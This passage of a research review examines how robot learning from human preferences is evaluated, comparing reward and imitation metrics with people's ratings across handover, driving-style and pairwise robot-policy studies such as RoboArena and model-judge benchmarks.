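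Participants in the study by Dennler and colleagues ranked the most informative queries last, probably because the way the robot chooses these queries can hide its progress. The robot learns most when it cannot predict the answer, so it chooses options that its current estimate scores equally. It also chooses options that differ a lot, because people answer those more reliably.

Suppose a handover has two features, slowness and height, both measured from the middle of their range, and the robot can produce any combination on a circle of radius 1. The person cares only about slowness, so the true weights are (1, 0), and the best handover is (1, 0), with a reward of 1. If the robot estimates the weights as (0.6, 0.8), the two most different handovers that it scores equally are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their true rewards are 0.8 and −0.8, so the person sees one good handover and one bad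 one. Once the estimate is exactly right, the pair becomes (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are handovers of middling speed, one high and one low. Both have a reward of 0, so the best option on the screen has become worse because the robot has learned.

An alternative, CMA-ES, samples options around its current best guess and moves the guess towards the ones people rank highly. The options improve, but they can look so similar that people struggle to rank them. Dennler and colleagues combined the two ideas in CMA-ES-IG. It samples many options around the current guess, sorts them into clusters and shows the centre of each cluster, so the options improve over time and still look different.

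Fourteen people then taught two real robots. One was an arm that handed over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the other was a small tabletop robot whose gestures had to express happiness, sadness or anger. Participants taught their own preferences by ranking three movements at a time. They did not know the names of the methods. After each session they rated how much the robot had adapted to them and how easy it was to use, and after every three sessions they ranked the methods. The first column of results below comes from simulated users on four other tasks, and the rest come from the participants.

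| Method | Weight similarity, simulated users | Adaptation (0 to 8) | Ease of use (0 to 8) | Preference (0 is worst, 2 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most informative queries | 0.92 | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |
| CMA-ES | 0.90 | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.90 | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |

Participants ranked CMA-ES-IG significantly above the other two methods and rated it as more adaptive than either. They also found it easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than the most informative queries. This fits the explanation, since CMA-ES-IG and the most informative queries both show options that are easy to tell apart. The p-values for the significant differences range from 0.009 to 0.033. All of these differences remain significant after correction within each measure, but none does after correction across all six comparisons.

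The simulated differences in accuracy are small on average. On one of the four tasks, choosing a robot's voice, CMA-ES-IG was 0.05 less accurate than the most informative queries, which is more than the maximum gap of 0.03 stated in the paper. In a separate simulation, CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32 features. The handovers had four learned features and the gestures six, a range in which the most informative queries were more accurate.

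Nobody measured how well the robots learned these 14 people's preferences, which had no ground-truth reward, so we can't conclude that people preferred a robot that had learned less about them. Real people may also have answered the different kinds of query with different amounts of error. A few held-out queries for each participant would have helped to settle whether the preferred robot had learned less.

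### Comparing the numbers with the ratings

The table sets the studies side by side, with a column for what participants saw of the robot's learning before they judged it.

| Study | People | Objective | What they saw | Numerical result | Perceived result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losey and colleagues, learning or not | 10 | Assigned | The arm's movement as they corrected it | Less force and time, better movement | More understanding and collaborative, not more predictable |
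| Losey and colleagues, one feature or all | 12 | Assigned | The arm's movement as they corrected it | Better weights on the harder task, mixed on the easier one | Fewer mistakes to undo, no greater sense of success |
| Jonnavittula and Losey | 10 | Assigned | The learned behaviour | More accurate weights, lower regret | Higher on all five scales |
| Bobu and colleagues | 12 | Assigned | Nothing at first, then a plot of each feature | Closer to an expert than to chance | Better teachers more confident from the start |
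| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | 12 | Assigned | Simulated movements between corrections | Higher reward when rerun offline | Better understanding of intent, no clear gain in ease |
| Tung and colleagues | 25 | Assigned | Queries | Higher reward correlation in three of four comparisons | Easier choices, less workload |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 | Assigned | Queries | Large gains from both factors | Gains from explanations only |
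| Dennler and colleagues | 14 | Their own | Queries, and the predicted best movement on request | None for these participants | More adaptive, preferred |

The two measures agreed best when teachers watched the resulting movement and the weaker method failed in an obvious way, by ignoring pushes or spilling coffee. They diverged when the improvement was in the robot's weights and teachers mostly saw queries. The size of the difference between methods also seems to matter. The FLEX questionnaire reused several statements from Losey and colleagues, including "The robot worked with me to complete the task." Collaboration ratings differed greatly between a robot that learned and one that didn't, but not significantly between three robots that all learned.

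Small samples can exaggerate the gap between computed rewards and people's opinions. Rewards vary less than opinions, so a dozen people can be enough to confirm an improvement in reward but too few to confirm one in opinion. When 12 people each try both methods, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Explanations reduced workload by 0.89 standard deviations, which is about that size, while the gains in reward were far larger. A small study will therefore often find that the robot improved but people did not notice, even if they did notice a little.

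Agreement is also less conclusive than it looks. Every study tested a method its own researchers had proposed, and the participants were mostly students and other people from a university campus. Most studies also compare only averages, so a method can score higher on both reward and ratings even if the people whose robots learned best were not the ones who approved most. Only Bobu and colleagues checked whether individuals who taught better also felt better about the result. Their study had 12 participants, so a correlation between the two would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant.

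The biggest gap is that no study measured how well a robot learned people's own preferences. Participants taught their own preferences in just one study, and the researchers could measure learning only in studies where they had assigned the goal.

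## Studies in which people judge behaviour they did not teach

Many robots learn from demonstrations, and researchers often test them by imitation error, the difference between what the robot does and what the demonstrator did. A low error shows that the robot has copied the demonstrator faithfully, but not whether the demonstrator wants a faithful copy.

In these studies, a person first does the task as usual, without trying to teach anything. Later, the same person judges several behaviours without knowing which one copies their own. Unlike people judging a robot they taught, these participants have no teaching effort to justify and don't know what the robot was supposed to learn. They also judge by their own preferences instead of an assigned objective. Driving suits this design because most adults already have a driving style and would be passengers in a self-driving car.

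### How people drive and how they want to be driven

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports such a study with 15 students. In the first session, participants drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a screen, a steering wheel and pedals. They returned on a later date as passengers and experienced four driving styles on each of four tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car. One style was a replay of their own driving and another of a different participant's. The researchers had recorded the other two themselves, one aggressive and one defensive.

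In a pilot study, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as its brakes, so the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed out small wobbles in the steering. Participants rated each ride on 7-point scales for comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

Basu and colleagues scored how defensive each style was, using features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed of turns. Participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012), although this test treated about 60 preferences from 15 people as independent. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on the first task participants on average preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own. Several had driven more cautiously on that task than the defensive car. One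 of them objected to a replay of their own driving because it left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

People were also poor at recognising their own driving style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which one that was. Perceived style had a correlation of 0.86 with preferred style but only 0.40 with actual style. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

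Participants' preferences may also have influenced their similarity ratings. They rated both in the same interview, so someone who enjoyed a ride may have assumed it resembled their own driving. Asking people to describe their driving in detail before the rides, then checking which ride fitted the description, would help separate the two explanations.

### Replaying a person's own steering

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) studied steering on a country road with more than 30 curves and four oncoming trucks. They recruited 42 people for a simulator that moved like a real car, but ten left early with motion sickness. The simulator controlled the speed while participants steered, and the researchers secretly recorded their paths.

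Participants then rode the same route, in clear weather and in rain, with a replay of their own steering and with three programmed styles. The passive style took curves gently and moved away from oncoming trucks, another kept to the centre of the lane, and a sporty one cut corners and allowed stronger acceleration. The table gives the average ratings.

| Rating | Passive | Lane centre | Own replay | Sporty |
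|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 8.34 | 7.94 | 6.96 | 5.73 |
| Comfort (out of 10) | 8.40 | 7.92 | 7.06 | 5.80 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.89 | 3.55 | 3.04 |

The replay scored significantly lower than the passive style on all three measures. Only 18% of participants clearly recognised it as their own driving, and 23% saw no similarity.

A replay imitates a person about as closely as any learning algorithm could, so this is strong evidence that people may not want a faithful copy. It is weaker evidence that they dislike their own style, because a replay also reproduces mistakes, and half of the participants had never driven in a simulator before. Participants might have liked their own driving with the mistakes removed, but Haselberger and colleagues tested only exact copies and predefined styles.

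Earlier results are mixed. In *Effect of environmental factors and individual differences on subjective evaluation*, 24 people in a simulator reacted more positively to a replay of their own drive. How people rate a copy of their own driving depends partly on the alternatives, since they may rate it below a well-designed cautious style but above a clumsy one.

### Making the copy more or less aggressive

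In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) developed a way to change how aggressive a copy of a person's driving is while keeping other parts of their style. They trained a neural network on drives by 30 people. It represents each driver's style as three numbers, which it uses to set the car's speed, following distance and lane changes. The researchers also trained it to predict drivers' answers to a questionnaire about aggressive driving, which showed them how to shift the three numbers to make the copy more aggressive or more cautious.

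One study tested a driving system with 24 new people on a simulated motorway with light traffic. Each person drove, then rode with a copy of their own style, a more aggressive version, a more cautious version, and one that was equally aggressive but differed in other ways. The copy matched people's speed with 93.6% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81% accuracy. Even so, more than 20% of participants preferred the aggressive version and more than 25% preferred the cautious one.

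All three studies found people who did not want a copy of their own driving, but they differ on what people wanted instead. On average, participants in the first two favoured caution, whereas those in *MAVERIC* were divided. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to find the aggressive version more competent and trustworthy than the copy, and more conscientious people tended to favour the cautious version. Schrum, Sumner and colleagues call these correlations exploratory. The study may also undercount the people who wanted something other than a copy, because every shift was the same size. Someone who wanted a slightly more cautious car might have chosen the copy over a much more cautious one.

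In Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 14 people drove a simulated car by hand, then rode in an automated one and adjusted its settings on a screen until they found the ride comfortable. The resulting rides were slower and smoother than their own driving, with longer gaps to the car in front and a more central position in the lane. Some of this may be due to the controller, which probably holds a lane more steadily than a person at any setting. The lower speeds and longer gaps are better evidence of what participants wanted, because they could adjust those directly.

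### A test on a real motorway

Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, tested 42 Mercedes-Benz employees on a German motorway. Participants drove normally on the outward journey. For the return journey, the researchers asked them to drive as they would want an automated car to drive. Participants then travelled the same route as passengers in an automated car that drove defensively. A safety driver supervised it, and the automated system was in control about 76% of the time.

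The researchers scored each drive from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), using its top speed, following distances and speeding. On a scale from −3 to 3, people whose own style was similar to the car's rated its comfort at 2.26 on average, while people who drove more aggressively rated it at 1.83. Safety ratings did not depend on the difference in style.

All participants rode in the same defensive car, and defensive drivers liked it more than aggressive drivers did. Vasile and colleagues interpret this as a preference for one's own style, which seems to conflict with most of the simulator results. But no participant rode in a copy of their own driving, and the aggressive drivers might have liked an aggressive car even less.

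Asking participants to demonstrate the driving style they wanted barely changed how they drove. The average score was 0.38 for normal driving and 0.36 for the desired style, which is not a significant difference. The automated car scored 0.18, and 26 of the 42 participants later named its style as one they would choose for an automated car. Some of them may have liked both styles, because the questionnaire allowed several answers. People may also find it hard to demonstrate the ride they want while they are driving.

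### When accurate imitation is the wrong target

Suppose someone normally drives 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, but as a passenger wants a gap of 2.2 seconds. One algorithm copies the 1.5-second gap, and another produces a gap of 1.9 seconds. The first has an imitation error of zero and the second has an error of 0.4 seconds. Choosing by imitation error would therefore favour the first, even though its gap is 0.7 seconds from what the person wants and the second's is only 0.3 seconds away.

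This does not make demonstrations useless. If people want to be driven differently from how they drive in a predictable way, an algorithm can learn the difference and correct for it. A simple model is

$$p_i = s_i + \delta + e_i$$

where $s_i$ is the gap that person $i$ leaves when driving, $p_i$ is the gap they want as a passenger, $\delta$ is an offset shared by everyone, and $e_i$ is that person's departure from it. If the departures are small, researchers can estimate $\delta$ by asking a few people and then apply it to everyone's demonstrations. If they are large, the car has to ask each passenger.

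Basu and colleagues propose learning such a deviation, and their results suggest that a person's own driving is a useful starting point. Nine of their 15 participants preferred a different style from their own on at least one task, so the other six apparently preferred their own on all four tasks. Someone choosing at random among four styles would do that once in 256 times. But using the same offset for everyone on every task would not be enough, because the direction of the difference varied between tasks in that study and between people in *MAVERIC*.

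Shah and colleagues found that, for most participants, the preferred automated style was on the opposite side of the average from their manual style, which they describe as an inverse relationship. A constant offset can also produce this pattern, although the result seems to count against one. Suppose two people drive at 120 and 130 km/h and choose to be driven at 100 and 110. The average of all four speeds is 115, so both manual speeds are above it and both chosen speeds are below it. But the faster driver still chose the faster ride, and each chose to be driven 20 km/h slower than they drive. If the researchers standardised the manual and automated drives together, a general shift towards caution could explain much of their result.

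Some newer systems let passengers set the driving style. *STAGE* (2026) still assumes that people expect an automated car to drive as they do, but its users control the car through a single style value, so they can also choose a different style. *Drive My Way* (2026) generates driving from instructions such as "conservative" or "aggressive", and its human evaluators judged whether video clips matched the intended style. Their judgements test whether the system follows the instruction, but not whether they would want to ride in the car.

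### Learning curves and game scores

A rising reward during training has a similar weakness to low imitation error. In *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, Akalin and Loutfi (2021) reviewed research on physical robots that interact with people, for example as tutors or companions. Eight of the papers they cite showed only how the learning progressed, without considering how a participant would perceive the learned behaviour. Another four had no evaluation beyond a short discussion of the policy.

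In six of those eight papers, the reward was the robot's own "well-being", a number that falls as its simulated needs build up. A learning curve can show whether the algorithm works, but with this reward it can't show whether people would enjoy the robot's company.

Ratings can also depend on who gives them. In one study that Akalin and Loutfi describe, participants and independent annotators rated whether a robot matched facial expressions to a conversation. The annotators gave higher ratings than the participants did. One suggested explanation is that participants did not always show the emotions they meant to convey, a mismatch that an outside observer could not see.

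*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with opinions on a larger scale. 241 people played the cooperative card game Hanabi with two of eight software agents. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them good reason to value a partner that helped them score. Yet the correlation between game score and their rating of the agent's teamwork was only 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when an agent that played at random was excluded.

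The two agents that scored best when paired with a range of other agents received low ratings from people. Both played cards they had enough information to identify as unplayable relatively often, and participants frequently flagged such moves as questionable. Hanabi is far from household robotics, but the result shows that even when people share a goal with their partner and can see the score, the score may be a poor guide to which partner they want.

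### What an average rating hides

Researchers who ask people directly still have to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose ten passengers rate two cars out of 10. Seven give car A an 8 and three give it a 2, while all ten give car B a 6. Car A has the higher average, 6.2 against 6, even though three passengers strongly dislike it.

One response is to build a separate policy for each person, but that requires a lot of feedback from everyone and a safety check of every policy. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which learns one policy for each of a few groups of users with similar preferences. Each user labels short clips as good or bad. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their labels, refits each model to its group, and repeats the two steps. Users outside a group also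 have a small influence on its model, which stops a small group's model from relying too heavily on a handful of labels. The algorithm then trains the policy for each group.

The researchers tested groupings with two, three and five policies on 30 simulated users and four simulated walking or running robots. Each user weighted three qualities differently, such as stability, steady direction and speed. The researchers measured average satisfaction among all users and among the least satisfied 30%. On Ant, the four-legged robot, PREC averaged 0.468 on a scale from 0 to 1 among all users, but 0.165 among the least satisfied.

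The two measures can also rank methods differently. Kim and colleagues removed parts of PREC to see what each contributed. The table shows two of these reduced versions on a two-legged walking robot.

| Version of PREC | All users | Least satisfied 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the influence of users outside the group | 0.551 | 0.364 |
| Without pre-training on unlabelled movements | 0.512 | 0.425 |

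The first version scored higher on average, but the worst-served people fared better with the second. Choosing between them requires a judgement about fairness, and reporting only the average would hide this. The complete method scored higher than both on both measures.

PREC has so far learned only from programs with fixed preferences, so it is not yet known whether real people fall into a few clear groups. The driving studies give some reason to expect people to differ. In Haselberger and colleagues' study, satisfaction with the replay varied more (standard deviation 2.36) than satisfaction with the passive style (1.57), though some of that variation may reflect how well each person drove in the simulator. Repeating the rides would show which differences between people are stable. Reporting each person's preferred style alongside the average would show how many people a single policy would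 leave dissatisfied.

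## Large-scale comparisons of robot policies by human evaluators

A general-purpose robot policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the basket", and turns them into movements. The driving studies could test every style on the same few roads, but nobody can list all the instructions a general-purpose policy might receive. Two laboratories that try the same instruction will also have different tables, lighting and cups. If one policy succeeds 60% of the time in one laboratory and another succeeds 50% of the time elsewhere, the first may have had easier tasks.

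Comparing policies in pairs reduces this problem. An evaluator gives both policies the same instruction in the same scene and says which did better, so conditions only have to match within each pair. The evaluator can also consider how the robot did the task, which a success rate doesn't measure. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that disturbing a policy's inputs can change its movements substantially even when it still succeeds. In *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), policies that successfully handed over a microphone differed in how often they took detours, corrected themselves or hesitated.

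### How RoboArena works

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general-purpose policies using a network of evaluators at seven universities. All the evaluators had the same model of robot arm, mounted on a movable table.

An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and gives the evaluator only two network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are. The evaluator then arranges a scene and writes any instruction they like. Policy A runs until it finishes or time runs out. The evaluator then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs policy B.

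After each comparison, the evaluator scores both policies' progress from 0 to 100, says which policy they preferred, and writes down why. Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide what makes one policy preferable. Evaluators earn a credit for every comparison they run, which they can use to have their own policies compared with others.

In 11% of the 612 comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. Either the scores were equal but the evaluator preferred one policy, or the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score. In one case, both policies picked up a cup that they should have pushed, then put it down. The evaluator preferred policy A because it returned to its starting position, while policy B kept grabbing at the cup. In another, both policies completed the task, but B did it on the first try, while A dropped the object too early and had to pick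 it up again.

Some of the mismatches between scores and preferences may come from coarse scoring. When neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver, one evaluator gave both the same score but preferred the policy that had at least left the cloth near another object. A finer progress score might have captured that difference. But evaluators who have to give both a score and a preference may feel that the two should agree, which would make mismatches rarer.

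### From votes to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry formula can turn these votes into a ranking by giving each policy a score that predicts how often it wins. But RoboArena's tasks vary greatly in difficulty, and a policy that is good at folding towels may be poor at opening drawers. Atreya and colleagues therefore assume that there are several hidden kinds of task. The probability that policy $p$ succeeds on a task of kind $t$ is

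$$q_{p,t} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_p + \psi_{p,t} - \tau_t)}}$$

where $\theta_p$ is the policy's overall ability, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of the task, and $\psi_{p,t}$ is how much better or worse than usual the policy does on that kind of task. A wins if it succeeds and B fails, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_t \nu_t \, q_{A,t}\,(1 - q_{B,t})$$

where $\nu_t$ is the share of tasks of kind $t$.

Suppose policy A has ability 1, policy B has ability 0, and neither has any special strengths. On a task of difficulty 0.5, A wins 39% of the time and B wins 14%. On a task of difficulty 5, A wins 1.8% of the time and B wins 0.7%. A is about 2.7 times as likely to win as B on both tasks. Difficulty therefore changes how often there is a clear winner, but only special strengths can change which policy a task favours.

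The model probably cannot learn much about those strengths. For each comparison, it receives only the two policies' identities and the result, with no information about the task. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so the data amount to 21 sets of wins, ties and losses. With the default of 60 kinds of task, the model has more than 500 adjustable parameters, and little except a penalty on large values constrains them.

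The resulting ranking was still accurate by the study's own test. After each comparison, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress, for 4,284 runs in total. Atreya and colleagues treated the ranking by average progress as correct. RoboArena's ranking was closer to it than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

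This is good evidence for testing on varied tasks. But it cannot show that preferences add anything to progress scores, because accuracy was measured against average progress. If evaluators had strongly disliked a policy that made good progress but hesitated, the preference ranking would have seemed less accurate. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both rankings.

### Equal success, different preferences

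A success rate can miss differences between policies that evaluators notice. For example, two hypothetical policies might each attempt the same 100 tasks and succeed on 60. Evaluators prefer the successful policy when only one succeeds, but if both succeed or both fail, they judge how the robots moved or how far they got.

| Outcome | Pairs | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 40 | 30 | 10 |
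| Both fail | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Only A succeeds | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Only B succeeds | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 35 |

The difference between the policies' Bradley-Terry scores is

$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62$$

The difference between the two policies is about 108 points on the Elo scale, which is used in chess and many AI rankings. With only 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 in log-odds. The policies would tie in a ranking by success rate.

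The overall difference also understates how much evaluators liked the way A worked. In the 60 pairs where both policies succeeded or both failed, evaluators preferred A 45 times, a difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The overall difference is smaller because evaluators were evenly split on the other 40 pairs.

A large difference in scores shows that evaluators consistently prefer policy A to policy B, but not how strongly. If A were always slightly faster and everyone noticed, it could win nearly every comparison, even if everyone would be happy with B. The evaluators' written reasons help to distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

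### When most attempts fail

The largest of these projects so far is *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is much bigger than RoboArena. The team collected 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites in September and October 2026, using four kinds of robot. They hired up to 30 full-time operators to run the tests in places such as homes, offices, food courts and factories. They compared five policies built for robots with three general AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In 901 comparisons between the two groups, the general models made more progress in 394 and the robot policies in 265, with 242 ties.

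No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories. At such low rates, it is hard to tell from success alone which policy is better. If two policies each succeed 10% of the time, independently of each other, both will fail in 81% of pairs. Preferences and progress scores can still distinguish the policies, but preferring one failure to another only shows which was less bad, and a user may not want either robot.

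RoboColosseum's main ranking is based on whether each policy succeeded, adjusted for the difficulty of the task, which the model estimates from the results and from operators' ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Operators also record which policy they prefer, but the main ranking does not use these preferences.

Which policy evaluators prefer may also depend on the robot. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues gave the five robot policies the same 100 demonstrations of each task. The policies' rankings on different kinds of robot agreed only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

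### Judging videos of simulated robots

Real-robot comparisons need someone to reset the scene after every run. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing policies in simulation. Its software automatically rebuilds a scene from a video of a real robot. It works out where the camera was, makes three-dimensional models of the objects, fills in the background and adjusts the simulated arm to move like the real one. Policies then attempt the task in the simulated scene.

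Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched pairs of these videos. They described what each robot did, then chose the one that performed better or called a tie. They made 8,749 comparisons of six policies. Jangir and colleagues also used a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret both images and text, to score the robots' progress from the video frames and simulator data, such as object positions. Its ranking of the policies matched the workers' exactly.

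Rankings can match exactly even when judgments of individual videos differ, because errors in both directions can cancel out over thousands of comparisons. A policy can also get a high automatic score by luck. Jangir and colleagues describe one that scored well by slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench, where the target object happened to be in the way.

The evidence that these rankings hold for real robots is thin. Jangir and colleagues recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and tried three policies on it. Two succeeded and one failed, both in simulation and in reality. The researchers did not attempt a wider check because many scenes are difficult to recreate precisely.

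### A model in place of the human judge

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) go further by using vision-language models to make the comparisons. They built a simulation of a two-armed humanoid robot and seven tabletop tasks, then trained six policies separately on real and simulated data. A model describes the robot's progress, smoothness, continuity and contact with objects in each simulated video. It then compares the descriptions of two videos and has to choose a winner. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these choices into scores.

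Averaged over eight models, the correlation between the scores and the policies' success rates on the real robot was .978 (Pearson) and .957 (Spearman). The Pearson correlation is less impressive than it looks, because three of the policies succeeded 54% to 66% of the time and the other three 2% to 7%. A judge that only sorted the policies into a good group and a bad group, without ranking them within each, would have a Pearson correlation of .99. The Spearman correlation is more informative, because that judge would reach only .88. Six of the eight models had a Spearman correlation of .943, which is what swapping two neighbouring policies would produce, and the other two matched the real ranking perfectly.

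Wang and colleagues also compared the models' judgments with people's. Three annotators chose between the videos in each of 200 pairs, and the models agreed with the majority choice 88.5% to 93% of the time. The paper gives the average as 91.9%, but its eight figures average 90.9%. On a standard set of simulated tasks, average agreement was 82.9%. The annotators followed the same judging protocol as the models, so the test shows that models can apply the researchers' criteria much as people do, but not that people would choose those criteria themselves.

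Many of the 200 pairs were probably easy to judge, since half of the policies almost always failed, but subtle cases are harder. When the researchers reversed the order of the two videos, the models changed their choice 8.5% of the time. For nearly tied pairs, the models slightly favoured the first video.

Figures like these also depend on which videos and tasks are in the test. In *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), the best of nine judges put 87.6% of video pairs in the same order as human scores, but the test used only 50 videos. Tian and colleagues tested their reward models on 723 tasks from RoboArena, of which 427 involved picking things up and placing them and only 47 involved tools. An average over all the tasks would therefore mostly reflect the simpler pick-and-place tasks.

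*ROOT* (2026) uses three model judges to rate how well simulated robots perform movements such as a crab-like walk. It interprets these ratings together with simulator measurements, because a movement can look plausible on video even when the robot makes contact in the wrong pattern. It also asks people which of two unlabelled videos better matches the requested behaviour.

### Predicting success is not predicting approval

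A video model can also replace the simulator. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present HF-WM, a model that predicts what a camera would see if a robot made a given sequence of movements. They took six RoboArena policies and 90 sessions in which all six had attempted the same task. For each attempt, HF-WM used the first camera image and the policy's movements to generate a video of the rest. GPT-5 then judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded.

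Across the six policies, the predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at .983 and differed from them by 2.4 percentage points on average. This is an impressive result for predicting success, although errors on individual attempts could again cancel out in the success rates.

The result compares only success rates, so it does not show whether HF-WM can predict which policies people will like. In the made-up case above, HF-WM could correctly predict that both policies succeed on 60 tasks without indicating that evaluators preferred A in 65 of 100 pairs. To test whether it can predict preferences, the researchers would have to show a judge pairs of generated videos and compare its choices with the preferences that RoboArena's evaluators recorded for the real runs. The most useful pairs would be those in which both policies succeeded.

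*AnyRank* (2026), by contrast, describes existing simulators and video models as only weak predictors of real performance over conditions as varied as RoboArena's. The two findings may be compatible. Tu and colleagues began each video with an image from the real session and used the policy's movements from that session. It is harder to predict how a policy will do in scenes where it has never run.

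*MESA* (2026) comes closer to testing approval, because it compares success rates in simulation with scores based on RoboArena's human preferences. The rankings were broadly consistent, with the same two policies at the top, but two in the middle swapped places in one set of tasks. This suggests that people usually prefer the policies that succeed more often when policies differ greatly in ability, as they do now. That may become less reliable as policies improve and most attempts succeed, because people will then mostly be choosing between different ways of succeeding.

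### Who is judging

RoboArena's evaluators come from robotics laboratories, and several also designed the project or wrote the paper. Some had helped to develop policies that they were comparing, which is a good reason to hide the policies' identities. Even with the identities hidden, an experienced evaluator might have recognised a policy from its behaviour, such as one that was often inactive.

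Researchers are well placed to judge a policy's competence because they know what the robot can do and can tell a skilful grasp from a lucky one. In their published reasons, they mostly praise policies for being decisive or effective and criticise them for being sluggish, distracted or slow to get a grip. Someone who lives with a robot would probably value competence too, but might care more about whether the robot is noisy, startles the children or comes too close to a laptop.

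The evaluators write their own instructions, so they know what they meant. In that respect they resemble real users more than participants who have to teach an assigned objective do. But they usually choose an instruction to test the robot rather than because they want the result. For example, one evaluator told a policy to "do absolutely nothing", and it moved anyway.

Jangir and colleagues describe their Mechanical Turk workers as "everyday end-users", the people robots are meant to serve. The workers are closer to the general public than robotics researchers are, but to take part they had to agree with the researchers on at least eight of ten clear-cut pairs. They were then asked which robot performed better, not which they would want at home, and they judged from short videos of a simulated arm handling objects that weren't theirs. RoboColosseum's operators see real robots, sometimes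 in real homes, but they do so as part of their job.

An inexpensive study could test how much robot rankings depend on who the evaluators are and what they are asked. Researchers could show the same pairs of videos to roboticists, crowd workers and prospective users, such as people with limited arm movement. Each group would say, in random order, which robot did the task better and which they would rather have in their home. If the answers matched across groups and questions, existing rankings would be a reasonable guide to what users want. Videos would still not show what people notice only after living with a robot.

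The same test could include model judges, which researchers have so far mostly checked against annotators or success rates. *InterSocialBench* (2026) moves in this direction by comparing people's preferences with those of language models in 210 situations involving a companion robot at home. For example, when someone is upset but trying to work, the robot could offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. The benchmark records which responses people find appropriate and which they would choose first, so a model can miss someone's first choice and still pick a response they find appropriate. It also tests for an error that averages can hide, where a model favours responses that are popular overall but does not reflect how much people differ in a particular situation.
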